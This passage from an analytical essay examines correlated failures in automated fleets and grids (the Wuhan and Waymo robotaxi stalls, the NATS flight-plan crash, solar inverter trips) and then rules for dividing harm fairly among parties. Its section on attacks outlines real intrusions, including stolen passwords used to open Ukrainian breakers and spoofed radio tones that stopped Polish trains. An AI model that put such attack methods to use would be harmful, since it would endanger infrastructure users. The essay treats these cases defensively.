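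The police blamed a "system failure" and said they were still investigating. Little else is known about the cause. Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that it would publish the findings, but Baidu had not disclosed the cause five months later, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a Chinese report on the service's return.

Two explanations for the stoppage have circulated. One is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought this more likely than a fault in the driving software. An automated message in one stranded car also mentioned a "network issue". In July, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article marking a hundred days since the stoppage, stated as fact, without citing a source, that the lost connection had triggered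 a rule to stop on the spot. The other explanation is that Baidu's engineers ordered the cars to stop and collect data, according to an unnamed source cited by Carscoops, which also put the number of cars at about 200.

These explanations call for different repairs. If the connection failed, it was a single point of failure, and the cars stopped because each had a rule to stop without it. The cars may still have been able to drive. One passenger's car moved off the main carriageway once its emergency call system responded, which suggests that at least that car could. A second connection would help, and so would a rule that lets a car without a connection drive on to a safe place. If engineers ordered the cars to stop, the connection was working, and a second one would have delivered the same order. The repair would then be to limit what the centre can order at one time, for example by sending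 any stop command to a few cars first.

Regulators acted before anyone had published a cause. In April, three government agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their own safety monitoring. China also stopped issuing new licences for highly automated vehicles, which kept companies from enlarging their fleets or entering new cities. Both reports come from unnamed people quoted in *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star. Reuters could not immediately confirm the freeze, but later events are consistent with it. On 23 July, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that China was authorising robotaxis again after several months, and *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) reported that the self-driving company Momenta had obtained a test licence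 in Shenzhen. In August, Apollo Go quietly resumed work in a few outlying districts of Wuhan, away from the busiest streets.

China issued its first compulsory safety standard for self-driving cars on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The standard specifies when and how a car must carry out a "minimum risk manoeuvre", according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). According to 凤凰网科技, the draft sent for approval in June required a car to rely on its own equipment to respond sensibly when its communications are unstable or its remote helpers can't be reached.

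### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Three months before Wuhan, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. The robotaxi company Waymo had prepared its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle halts and then takes its turn. Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

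Sometimes, though, a car would send a request for a person to confirm that its choice was safe before it went on. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. With so many signals out at once, the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited in the road for a reply. More than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) in its account of a city hearing in March 2026. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

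The cars all followed the same rule, which was to request help from the office when a situation was unclear. The power cut triggered that rule in all of them, and their requests converged on the office, the only part of the system with a fixed capacity. Neither the cars nor the office had broken down.

At the hearing Waymo declined to disclose how many remote staff it has for each car, so the figures here are invented. Suppose ten people answer requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, so they can handle 20 requests a minute. On a normal day five requests arrive each minute and hardly any car waits. Even at 19 a minute, the average wait would be only about a minute. But if 30 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After an hour 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to join the queue will wait half an hour.

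Stalled cars also make the requests harder to answer, since each car is now surrounded by traffic. If an answer takes 40 seconds instead of 30, capacity falls to 15 a minute. The backlog after an hour is then 900 requests and the wait is an hour, twice as long as with 30-second answers.

If the cars sent half as many requests, 15 would arrive each minute, the ten people could answer them all, and no backlog would form. Waymo chose this remedy, announcing updates that tell the whole fleet about regional power cuts. With this information from the centre, each car can make more of the decisions itself and cross dark junctions "more decisively". Waymo also announced a system for sorting requests by urgency.

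With fewer checks, more mistakes go uncorrected, though this is hard to see. Suppose one request in a thousand leads a person to correct a mistake. Cutting 15 requests a minute removes 900 checks an hour, so roughly one mistake an hour would go uncorrected somewhere in the city. That may well be justified when the alternative is a blocked ambulance, but it moves risk from people who need the road to people at the junction. The change also gives the fleet another shared input. If a message wrongly reported a power cut, every car that received it would start driving less cautiously at the same time.

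The other way to shorten the queue is to add staff. Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles, in force since 30 October 2026, require one remote safety officer per car by default and allow at most three cars per officer, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide. If each answer took 30 seconds, an officer with three cars could answer them all within 90 seconds, even if every car in the city requested help at once. But 1,500 cars would need 500 officers on duty, which would remove much of the reason for having robotaxis.

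### Cars that block one another

Photographs from San Francisco show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who writes on automated driving, argues from this that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars before others, or several together. This conclusion is in tension with Waymo's remedy. Freeing cars in this way is difficult for a company that treats each car as independent and not as part of a larger system.

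Suppose three robotaxis are waiting one behind another in a lane, and the rear car sent its request first and the front car sent its request last. Staff who take requests in order of arrival will clear the rear car and then the middle car, but neither can move until the front car does. By the time staff reach the front car, the traffic may have changed so much that the other two have to ask again. Somebody who could see all three would answer the front car first. Smith suspects that poor handling of requests is a problem across the industry, and that it can make delays spiral well beyond what a staff shortage would explain.

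Giving each car more discretion doesn't solve this and could make it worse. A car with more discretion may enter a junction that the cars ahead haven't cleared and block the cross street as well. Still, both remedies can be right, because discretion reduces the number of requests and a view of the whole jam helps with the rest. A centre also has time to act, since untangling stopped cars takes minutes, while a car has to brake within half a second.

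Smith raises two other possibilities that would defeat any system of remote help. The power cut might have taken down the wireless networks, so that no advice could reach the cars, or the cars might have received advice and rejected it as unsafe. Waymo's later account of a backlog makes both less likely for that day, but a larger disaster could easily take down the networks too.

### A backup that read the same flight plan

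Engineers usually give a central system a backup, but both can fail together. NATS, the company that runs most of Britain's air traffic control, lost its main computer for processing flight plans and the backup within 20 seconds of each other on 28 August 2023, one of the country's busiest travel days of the year.

NATS and an independent review for the Civil Aviation Authority both traced the failure to a valid plan that an airline had filed for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris through British airspace. The route included two waypoints with the same three-letter code, DVL, one at Devils Lake in North Dakota and the other at Deauville in northern France. When the software tried to work out where the flight would leave British airspace, it matched the code to the wrong waypoint and produced a route that made no sense. It had no instruction for this case, so it shut down to avoid passing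 false data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan, ran the same software and shut down too.

The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans since 2018 without encountering this combination. It had enough stored data for about four hours of normal work, but engineers needed about six hours to restore automatic processing. In the meantime, staff entered plans by hand, which was far slower, so NATS restricted the number of flights. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

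A duplicated system can be much weaker than it looks if both computers can fail for the same reason. If two computers each fail on one day in 1,000, independently, both fail on the same day about once in a million days. If one failure in ten has a shared cause, both fail about once in 10,000 days, a hundred times as often. Adding a third identical computer would hardly change that figure. A backup with different software might have rejected the single plan and kept working. The same software might have done so too if it had been programmed to set aside any plan it couldn't interpret.

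Shutting down was defensible because false data about an aircraft's route could have been dangerous, and nobody was hurt in the air. But the designers had chosen to have the system stop processing all flight plans when it couldn't handle one of them.

### Solar inverters that tripped together

Solar installations do not all depend on one control room. Each has an inverter, which converts its output to alternating current and disconnects from the grid if its own measurements look dangerous. In southern California on 16 August 2016, smoke and heat from the Blue Cut wildfire caused short circuits on high-voltage lines. After one of these short circuits, the grid lost nearly 1,200 megawatts of solar power.

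NERC's investigation traced about 700 megawatts of the loss to the way the inverters measured frequency. The short circuit distorted the voltage for a few thousandths of a second, and inverters at many solar farms misread the distortion as a frequency below 57 hertz, at which they were set to disconnect immediately. The grid's actual frequency never fell below about 59.9 hertz. Much of the remaining loss came from inverters that paused because the voltage had dipped below another common setting. The investigators recommended a short delay before disconnecting, which would have given the inverters time to measure the frequency correctly.

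Germany found a similar fault before it caused a blackout. Its rules had required rooftop solar systems to disconnect as soon as the grid's frequency rose above 50.2 hertz. This was harmless when such systems were rare, but after a solar boom, their simultaneous disconnection could have removed several times the 3,000 megawatts that the European grid keeps in reserve for a sudden loss. A 2012 ordinance required the owners of hundreds of thousands of existing systems to switch to thresholds spread between 50.3 and 51.5 hertz, so that the systems would disconnect a few at a time.

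The German repair was coordinated centrally, although each inverter still operated independently. Separately controlled machines don't become different on their own, because manufacturers copy the same standard and installers leave the factory settings alone. Somebody who knows about all the machines has to assign them different settings, as ERCOT does when it staggers the thresholds of its relays.

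### Attacks on a centre and attacks on messages

An attacker who breaks into a control centre can take over every machine it controls. On 23 December 2015, intruders used stolen passwords to take over the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. They opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations while operators watched, and about 225,000 customers lost power. The companies restored power within hours by sending crews to close the breakers by hand, which was possible only because the substations still worked without the control centre.

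Without a centre, some attacks require a separate break-in for each machine, such as tampering with a car's brakes. But one false message can trigger many machines that act independently on what they receive. In August 2023 somebody stopped about 20 trains in Poland by broadcasting three tones on the railway's radio frequency, as Wired reported at the time. The tones are an emergency signal that makes any locomotive receiving them brake. The signal had no protection against imitation, so the attacker needed only cheap radio equipment, not access to a railway computer.

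Aircraft are vulnerable to a milder version of this. In January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that researchers had transmitted false aircraft positions to TCAS II and that such signals could trigger resolution advisories. CISA considered an attack outside a laboratory unlikely. But under the rule adopted after Überlingen, pilots would follow a convincing false advisory over a controller's instructions, just as they would a real one.

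Digital signatures would have stopped the Polish attack. Connected cars already sign their messages, which lets a receiver check that a message comes from approved equipment and that nobody has altered it. But a signature can't prove that the content is true, because a stolen or modified unit can sign a warning about an obstacle that doesn't exist. Each car therefore needs to check warnings against its own cameras and other cars' reports. This check works best when the car's cameras show that the action requested in a false message is unnecessary. It fails when the reported hazard would be out of view, which is also when radio warnings are most useful.

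Most "independent" fleets also rely on a central server for software updates, though their owners may not think of it as a centre. An attacker who controlled it could change the rules in every car without sending any driving orders. The company can reduce the danger by requiring several people to approve each update and by releasing it to a few cars first. But when an update repairs a dangerous fault, staged release leaves some passengers exposed for longer in order to protect the whole fleet.

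### When stopping does harm

When many machines stop together, the harm grows faster than their number. Two cars stopped side by side on a two-lane road block all traffic, including ambulances, whereas one would leave a lane open. Engineers have long treated stopping as the safe response to trouble, which is usually right for one machine but not for many at once.

A robotaxi that loses its connection can stop where it is, drive on until it finds somewhere to pull over, or finish its trip. Stopping at once endangers its passengers and the drivers behind. Driving on spares them but slightly raises the risk to everyone along the route, since no one can help remotely if the car meets something it can't handle. The choice should depend on what has failed. If the cameras have failed, stopping in the lane may be the least bad choice, but a car that has lost only the network still has working cameras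 and brakes and can probably reach the roadside, which Zhu said the Wuhan cars should ideally have done.

The technical term for where a car ends up is a "minimal risk condition". Smith has argued for years that the definition needs a minimum standard, so that a company can't apply it to a car standing in a live lane. On this view, a car that pauses in moving traffic to wait for remote help, where a human driver would not pause, arguably belongs at Level 3, where the car may still call on a person, rather than Level 4, where no human needs to take over. The change would matter to cities because they could tell from the level how much help a car will need when something goes wrong.

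Every car also needs a fallback that doesn't depend on whatever has just failed. When cars stopped in Wuhan, passengers pressed the emergency button or called customer service. This channel was meant to help one passenger in trouble but had to serve all of them at once, and some waited half an hour or more for an answer.

Shared failures can overwhelm recovery crews in the same way. The Shanghai rules require a company to send staff to an immobilized driverless car within 15 minutes. One crew would nearly always be enough for the fleet of 500 cars that break down independently. If 100 cars stop together and each takes a crew half an hour, ten crews would need five hours to clear them. San Francisco's police officers and firefighters have been making up for the shortage of crews, and at the March hearing both the city and Waymo agreed that the company relies on them too much. Smith and the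 legal scholar Matt Wansley have called for companies and local officials to plan together for lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and blocked roads. The SFCTA is now using federal money to work on such a plan with a neighbouring county, and the city's supervisors have asked Waymo to take part.

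## Total harm, fair shares and what fairness costs

When a hundred robotaxis stop at once, recovery crews have to reach some of them last. Whoever plans the recovery needs a rule for dividing up the waiting time, just as grid operators need one for power cuts and air traffic managers need one for delays. The choice of rule can matter more than the choice between a central controller and independent machines.

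### One power cut under different rules

Suppose a grid operator must cut 300 megawatts and can take them from any combination of three districts that each use 300. Each lost megawatt does 1 unit of harm in district A, 1.1 in district B and 3 in district C, however many megawatts the district has already lost.

The rule of least total harm cuts power wherever losing a megawatt does the least harm. District A goes dark, B and C lose nothing, and the total harm is 300. In the earlier example of the water heaters and the factory, the plan with the least total harm still spread the cuts, because each further megawatt harmed its owner more than the last. Here the harm per megawatt is constant within each district, so the rule keeps cutting A until A has no power left. B keeps its power because each megawatt cut there does a tenth more harm. If someone had underestimated A's harm per megawatt by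 15%, the same rule with the correct figures would black out B instead. Splitting the cut evenly between A and B would halve A's loss and raise the total harm only to 315, so a limit on how much any one district can lose may add little to the total.

Equal shares can mean equal megawatts or equal losses. If each district gives up 100 megawatts, the harms are 100, 110 and 300, for a total of 510, and C bears well over half of it. To equalize the losses, the operator has to find the harm x for which

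x/1 + x/1.1 + x/3 = 300

The answer is about 134. A gives up 134 megawatts, B 122 and C 45, and the total harm is about 401.

A max-min rule applied to losses makes the largest loss as small as possible, which here also means 134 each. It differs from strict equality when someone can't lose that much. If A had only 100 megawatts to give, strict equality would limit everyone's loss to 100 and free only 224 megawatts. The max-min rule would take all of A's power and impose about 161 units of harm on each of the others. Another weakness of strict equality is that a system can achieve it by treating everyone equally badly, as seen in the delay figures for the drones over Vienna.

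Proportional fairness measures each party's gains and losses as percentages of the benefit it keeps. It picks the division where no change would make the total gains exceed the total losses. Suppose each district has 200 megawatts left. If one megawatt moves from A to C, A loses half a percent of its benefit and C gains half a percent, so there is no net gain. The rule therefore cuts 100 megawatts from each district, and the greater harm per megawatt in C doesn't affect the result.

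The districts could also take turns, each going dark for a third of the time. This does the same total harm as equal megawatts if harm is proportional to time without power. Often it isn't. A freezer, for example, survives two hours without power but not two days, so short turns can do less harm. A lottery would instead pick one district to go dark throughout. With equal chances the expected harm is again 510, although the actual harm will be 300, 330 or 900. Chances of 44.6%, 40.5% and 14.9% would give every district the same expected loss of 134. Taking turns works only when the system can move the harm from one party to another, which rules it out for a car crash. A lottery could still be used there, but it leaves one party with the whole loss.

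Priority by prior claim follows an order that existed before the shortage, such as the terms of a contract or the date of connection. If C is the newest district and the newest customers lose power first, the total harm is 900. If C has a contract for guaranteed supply and B has the next best claim, the rule cuts off A, which happens to produce the least total harm.

| Rule | Harm to A | Harm to B | Harm to C | Total |
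|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Least total, but no district loses more than half its power | 150 | 165 | 0 | 315 |
| Equal losses, or max-min applied to losses | 134 | 134 | 134 | 401 |
| Lottery with weighted chances (expected harm) | 134 | 134 | 134 | 401 |
| Equal megawatts, or proportional fairness | 100 | 110 | 300 | 510 |
| Equal turns, or a lottery with equal chances (average harm) | 100 | 110 | 300 | 510 |
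| Prior claim, with C the newest district | 0 | 0 | 900 | 900 |

### Between the sum and the worst-off

An operator doesn't have to choose between caring only about the total and caring only about the worst-off. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, use a family of objective functions that economists developed to cover the ground between them:

W = Σ uⱼ^(1−α) / (1−α)

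Here uⱼ is the benefit party j receives, and α, which is zero or more, measures aversion to inequality. When α is 0, W is the sum of the benefits. When α is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so W is instead the sum of the logarithms of the benefits, and maximizing it gives proportional fairness. As α grows without limit, the result approaches the max-min rule. When α is 2, a small gain to one party counts four times as much as the same gain to a party with twice the benefit.

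In the example, full power is worth 300 to A, 330 to B and 900 to C. Maximizing W then divides the cut like this, with rounded figures:

| α | Harm to A | Harm to B | Harm to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 157 | 157 | 0 | 314 |
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 300 | 510 |
| 2 | 63 | 81 | 489 | 634 |
| No limit (max-min) | 32 | 62 | 632 | 727 |

Contrary to what most people would expect, C loses more as the aversion to inequality increases. The formula is based on the benefit each district has left, and C counts as rich because it gets three times as much benefit as A from every megawatt. That may be reasonable if C's electricity runs a profitable smelter, but it is perverse if the electricity runs ventilators. The max-min rule takes fewer megawatts from C than from any other district when applied to losses, but the most from C when applied to remaining benefits. An instruction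 to protect the worst-off therefore means little until somebody decides whether to measure losses or remaining benefits.

One way around the problem is to rescale the benefits so that every party's best possible outcome counts the same. On that scale, the max-min rule takes 100 megawatts from each district.

### The price of fairness

A fair rule usually gives up some total benefit. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *The Price of Fairness*, define that price as

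(largest possible total benefit − total benefit under the fair rule) / largest possible total benefit

Full power for all three districts would be worth 1,530. The rule of least total harm preserves 1,230 of that. Equal megawatts preserve 1,020, which is 210, or about 17%, less than the least-harm rule. Equal losses preserve about 8% less. These percentages look small partly because they are measured against the benefit that remains. Measured by harm, equal megawatts do 70% more than the least-harm rule.

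How high can the price go? For n parties, Bertsimas and colleagues proved that it is at most

1 − 4n/(n+1)² for max-min fairness

1 − (2√n − 1)/n for proportional fairness

| Parties | Highest price of max-min fairness | Highest price of proportional fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 9% |
| 4 | 36% | 25% |
| 10 | 67% | 47% |
| 100 | 96% | 81% |

The proof requires that the largest possible benefit be the same for every party and greater than zero. The set of possible outcomes must be convex, which means that if two divisions are possible, so is any mixture of them. Taking turns or drawing lots usually makes such mixtures possible. The set must also be compact, which roughly means that benefits have a ceiling and the system can reach the best outcomes. Without convexity, the share of total benefit lost to fairness can come arbitrarily close to 100%, even with two parties.

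The three districts do not meet the first condition, because C's best outcome is worth 900 and A's only 300. Without rescaling, the max-min rule reduces their total benefit by about 35%, well above the 25% limit for three equal parties. The 2012 paper gives a looser bound for unequal parties, which is 64% when one party's best outcome is worth three times another's.

These are worst cases, but simple systems can reach them. Take two data cables that can each carry one unit of traffic. One user needs only the first cable, another needs only the second, and a third has to send everything through both. Total traffic is highest, at 2 units, if the operator shuts out the third user. Max-min fairness gives all three users half a unit, for a total of 1.5, which is exactly 25% less. The total falls because each unit for the third user takes a unit from both of the others. Where everyone uses the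 scarce resource about equally well, fairness reduces the total little or not at all, however many parties share it.

### Landing in timetable order

American air traffic managers adopted a fair rule long before anyone had calculated its effect on total delay. When bad weather reduces the number of landings an airport can handle, the FAA runs a ground delay program, which holds flights at their departure airports. *An Analysis of Resource Rationing Methods for Collaborative Decision Making* (Ball, Vossen and Hoffman, 2003) describes how it works. The FAA first assigns the remaining landing slots in the order of the original timetable, a method known as ration-by-schedule. Each airline can then cancel flights and move its other flights among the slots it holds, and the FAA periodically reallocates unused slots.

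The older method ranked flights by their latest estimated arrival times. An airline that reported a late flight could lose its place in the queue and suffer a second delay, and an airline that reported a cancellation could lose the slot to a competitor. So airlines had good reason not to report delays and cancellations, and managers worked with poor information. *Enhancements to the FAA Ground-Delay Program Under Collaborative Decision Making* describes how the FAA, the airlines and two technical organizations reformed the system with real-time data exchange, new methods of assigning slots and new software. The new programs began in 1998.

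An example shows why an airline now benefits from reporting a cancellation. Five flights from airlines X, Y and Z are due between 9:00 and 9:15, but the airport can land only one every ten minutes.

| Flight | Due | Slot by timetable order | Slot after Y cancels its first flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's first | 9:00 | 9:00 | 9:00 |
| Y's first | 9:05 | 9:10 | Cancelled |
| X's second | 9:10 | 9:20 | 9:10 |
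| Z's only flight | 9:12 | 9:30 | 9:30 |
| Y's second | 9:15 | 9:40 | 9:20 |

Y can't use its empty 9:10 slot, because its second flight can't arrive before 9:15. X's second flight can use that slot, so it moves up, and Y receives X's 9:20 slot in exchange. Y's second flight lands twenty minutes earlier than planned. If every flight had moved up one place instead, Y would have gained only ten minutes from its own cancellation. No flight lands later than before, and the FAA learns early that a flight isn't coming.

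Ration-by-schedule is a rule of prior claim, with the timetable as the claim. At a single airport it also does well by the other standards. As with the forty aircraft in fog, the landing order doesn't change the total delay as long as no slot stays empty. Timetable order also keeps the longest delay as short as possible, because some aircraft has to take the last slot and the one due last waits least for it. An airline that wanted a different rule would have had trouble arguing that this one was wasteful or cruel. (It isn't neutral, since flights already in the air escape the delay and airlines with large timetables hold most of the claims.)

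The rule does become wasteful when some delays do more harm than others. If a plane with 50 passengers is due just before one with 300, and the slots are ten minutes apart, letting the larger plane land first saves 2,500 passenger-minutes. A nationwide plan offers many more chances to make such swaps, because each flight needs a place at two airports and in the airspace between them. Delays added an estimated $10 billion to US passenger airlines' direct operating costs in the year to September 2008, according to figures that Bertsimas and colleagues cite.

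Since the 1980s, researchers had been publishing methods for minimizing the total cost of delay, which were expected to cut total delay by almost a tenth. The FAA used hardly any of them. Bertsimas and colleagues attribute this mainly to fairness, since some airlines would have gained while others might have been worse off than under ration-by-schedule. The airlines that gained would not have had to compensate the others. Dishonest reporting was probably a problem too, because airlines, like the factory in the electricity example, would have had an incentive to exaggerate their costs.

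For their 2012 paper, Bertsimas and colleagues tested whether a fair plan could keep most of the saving. They used records of about 4,000 flights by four airlines at 54 airports on two days of bad weather. They counted as an airline's benefit the minutes of delay it avoided compared with ration-by-schedule, so no airline could end up worse off than before. These are the results for 13 May 2005, in minutes:

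| | Delay under ration-by-schedule | Saved under the largest total saving | Saved with α = 2 | Saved under max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline 1 | 13,985 | 0 | 930 | 967.5 |
| Airline 2 | 7,182 | 990 | 945 | 967.5 |
| Airline 3 | 15,239 | 990 | 945 | 967.5 |
| Airline 4 | 10,415 | 2,250 | 1,087.5 | 967.5 |
| All four | 46,821 | 4,230 | 3,907.5 | 3,870 |

The plan with the largest total saving gave more than half of it to one airline and nothing to another. Max-min gave every airline the same saving but reduced the total by 8.5%. On the other day, 27 July 2006, the plan with the largest total saving gave nothing to two of the four airlines, and max-min reduced the total by 5.6%. For four equal parties the reduction could have been as high as 36%, far more than on either day.

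It was a better guide when the researchers measured delay by passenger instead of by flight. Two of the airlines carried about 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as the others, so making the airlines' savings equal meant giving up larger savings. The loss from max-min rose to 31% on the first day and 27% on the second.

Two days of data from four airlines are too little to show how much fairness typically adds to total delay, and a planner working with uncertain forecasts would save less than one working from records. Whether a plan treats everyone the same also depends on the unit. The 967.5 minutes were 13% of airline 2's delay but only 6% of airline 3's. Still, the study suggests that the old proposals failed over a problem that could have been fixed with fairly little extra delay. On the first day, the max-min plan would have cut total delay by 8.3%, against 9.0% for the plan that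 ignored fairness.

Another approach keeps the timetable as the standard and allows limited deviations from it. Bertsimas and Gupta (2016), in *Fairness and Collaboration in Network Air Traffic Flow Management*, extend ration-by-schedule to a whole network by limiting how often one flight lands ahead of another that was due before it, and by how much. Airlines can trade slots in a second stage. On real data from six days, the program took less than half an hour for up to 25 airports, which is fast enough for planning hours ahead. An airline can check such a rule against the published timetable without trusting anyone's estimate of what a delay costs.

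### Routes that take longer for a few

Road traffic shows how small the gain from sacrificing a few people can be. Roughgarden's *How Unfair is Optimal Routing?* describes two roads between the same two places. In a version with numbers added, the main road takes 60 minutes if every driver uses it, and proportionally less if fewer do. The detour always takes 114 minutes. Drivers who choose for themselves all take the main road and arrive in an hour.

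A controller that minimizes total travel time sends 5% of the drivers on the detour. The other 95% now arrive in 57 minutes, and the average falls to 59.85. That saves nine seconds per driver on average, but the drivers on the detour travel 54 minutes longer than before.

Roughgarden also worked out how much the plan with the least total time can lengthen anyone's trip, compared with letting all drivers choose for themselves. If travel time rises in a straight line with traffic, the trip can be at most twice as long. If it rises with the p-th power of traffic, the limit is p + 1 times as long. A common formula for real roads uses the fourth power, so a trip could take up to five times as long, though only in extreme cases.

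When drivers choose for themselves, everyone making the same trip takes the same time, because anyone on a slower route would switch. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses show in *Fast, Fair, and Efficient Flows in Networks* that this equality needn't make trips much longer on average. With one origin, one destination and delays that rise linearly with traffic, the average trip is at most a third longer than under the plan with the least total travel time. Independent choice is fairer than central control in this comparison only because the controller is minimizing total travel time. A controller told to keep travel times equal would send everyone down the main road, as independent drivers do.

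A controller could also try to make the longest trip as short as possible. Correa and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard even in simple networks where delays grow linearly with traffic. A method that solved every case quickly would also give fast solutions to many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Minimizing the total is much easier to compute, which may be one reason engineers often choose it.

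Planners can compromise by minimizing total travel time while limiting how much longer one driver's trip can be than another's. In the two-road example, a limit of 50% would rule out the detour but add nine seconds per driver. In *Average Unfairness in Routing Games*, Su, Alanqary and colleagues (2026) consider such limits too strict because a single extreme trip can determine the result. They propose comparing the average trip with the quickest one, and prove that, for any given limit, this measure allows a total travel time at least as low as the usual comparison of the slowest trip with the quickest does, and often lower.

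That is unsurprising, because the average doesn't show how much longer some drivers' trips are. In the two-road example, the slowest trip is twice as long as the quickest, but the average trip is only 5% longer. The new measure makes sense if drivers take turns on the slow road, since each driver's average over many days is then close to the overall average. If the same drivers get the slow road every morning, the old measure describes their position better.

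### Dividing outages among households

Power engineers have taken up the same questions more recently. *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (de Carvalho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on local grids, much of it about whose solar panels must reduce their output when the lines are full. Minimizing the total loss tends to hurt the homes furthest from the substation, where voltage problems are worst. The studies use many different definitions of fairness and often don't explain their choice. Few calculate how much is lost by making the outcome fairer. The review finds that this loss usually falls on network companies, through higher costs or less renewable energy, but that customers in well-placed homes also lose when they have to reduce their output so that others can produce more.

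Outages raise a harder problem, because a household is either connected or not. In *Fairly Wired*, Hartman, Baghel and Segal-Halevi (2025) study countries where electricity demand regularly exceeds supply. They report that Nigeria produces about 175 kilowatt-hours per person a year and the United Kingdom about 4,800. They aim to maximize the share of time that the worst-served household has power, then the second-worst-served household's share, and so on.

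Suppose three homes need 3, 3 and 4 kilowatts and the supply is 5. The supply covers half the total demand, but no two of these homes fit within 5 kilowatts together, so each gets power only a third of the time. If four homes needed 1, 2, 3 and 4 kilowatts instead, the operator could pair 1 with 4 and 2 with 3, and everyone would have power half the time.

The problem is hard because it requires finding such groups. Even when every home has its own line to the power station, deciding whether all of them can have power at least half the time is NP-hard. The layout of the lines adds a further constraint, because a home at the end of a line can have power only when the homes before it do. In one of the paper's examples, three homes need 2 kilowatts each and the supply is 4 kilowatts. The second home's line runs through the first, while the third has its own line. The best plan gives the second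 and third homes power half the time each and the first home power all the time because of its position on the line.

Hartman and colleagues found a practical way around the difficulty for networks shaped like a tree, where only one path leads from the station to each home. Their method comes as close to the best plan as the operator likes, and the computing time grows at a manageable rate with the number of homes and the precision required. It repeatedly solves a simpler problem, in which it gives each home a weight and finds the group with the largest total weight that the grid can supply. It then combines these groups into a schedule. So a program that can only maximize a sum can, with the right weights, be used to produce a max-min result.

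Most local grids do operate as trees, but the model simplifies much else. It assumes that supply and demand stay constant. It also assumes that households care only about how many hours of power they get, not when, which is more realistic if they have batteries. An hour counts the same in every home, so a household with a ventilator gets no priority. The plan also requires a switch for every household, not just for every circuit. The problem remains open for networks with loops and for households with more complicated needs.

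Fairness also matters after a storm, when repair crews decide whose power comes back first. In *Human-Aware Power Restoration for Fair Outage Experience in Distribution Systems*, Dehghani, Salimi and Nazaripouya (2026) point out that restoring the most power as quickly as possible can leave remote customers waiting far longer than others. They divide the territory into one area per crew and adjust the boundaries until each area has the same expected number of failures. That number includes future failures, which they estimate from past records. For example, if one crew covered a city with 80% of the expected failures and another covered the surrounding countryside with 20%, the method would move the boundary into the city until each crew had half.

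However, giving each crew the same number of failures to repair doesn't guarantee equal waits. The rural crew has to drive further between repairs, so its customers may still wait longer. To equalize waits, the method would have to count driving time as part of each crew's workload and give the rural crew fewer repairs.

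## Whether central optimizers drift toward aggregate trade-offs

A central planner can divide repair work, power cuts or delays by any of several rules, so central control seems to leave the planner's aim open. One objection to central control is that central optimizers drift over time toward aggregate trade-offs, in which some people lose more because others together gain more. "Drift" could mean at least three different claims here, and each needs its own evidence.

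One claim is that people who build central systems tend to choose a sum as the objective function. This claim does not require the system to change once it is running.

Another is that a system which starts with a mixed aim, such as keeping both the total harm and the worst individual harm low, ends up choosing almost entirely by the total after some years of use. This can happen without anyone changing the formula. In the earlier example of a 300-megawatt power cut, each lost megawatt does 1 unit of harm in district A, 1.1 in B and 3 in C. Suppose the operator scores each plan by adding the total harm to the largest harm in any one district, and chooses the lowest score. Blacking out A scores 300 + 300 = 600. Sharing the cut so that A and B each suffer 157 units of harm scores 314 + 157 = 471, the lowest possible score. If a single controller then takes over twenty regions like this one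 and keeps the formula, sharing the cut in every region scores about 6,440. Blacking out all twenty A districts scores 6,000 + 300 = 6,300, so the controller does that instead.

The merger multiplied the total harm by twenty but didn't change the largest single harm, so the term that protected individual districts now has little effect. Here centralization itself moves the system toward minimizing the sum. Multiplying the protective term by twenty is an easy fix that restores the sharing of harm, but someone has to notice the problem first.

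Drift can also mean that many small decisions add up to an outcome nobody chose. In the earlier runway example, a plane with 300 passengers lands first and one with 50 waits ten minutes longer. If six large planes arrive in a row and the controller approves each swap on its own merits, the small plane lands an hour late. A rule that minimized total delay would have produced the same result, but nobody adopted such a rule or decided that an hour was acceptable.

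### The argument for drift

The case for expecting drift rests on four premises:

1. A centre that acts for many parties needs one score to compare its plans.
2. Sums are the easiest scores to measure and compute.
3. A controller that handles risk consistently and respects everyone's preferences has to use a weighted sum, by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi.
4. A centre has no special duty to any one party, so it has no reason to give one party's losses extra weight.

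If all four hold, they would explain why designers choose sums. They might also explain why a system drifts toward sums once it is in use, because the same pressures continue. They are less relevant to the runway example, where the controller had no overall objective.

### Whether a centre needs one score

A program can avoid combining all harms into a single sum in two common ways. It can use constraints, which rule out some plans before it scores the rest. The exemption for hospital circuits in Texas works this way, so utilities never have to decide how many homes must keep power to justify cutting off a hospital. A program can also rank its objectives, minimizing the most important quantity first and using the next one only to break ties. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in the 1950s that no single numerical score can represent such a strict ranking when two quantities vary continuously.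 Computers can still apply the ranking easily by solving one optimization problem after another.

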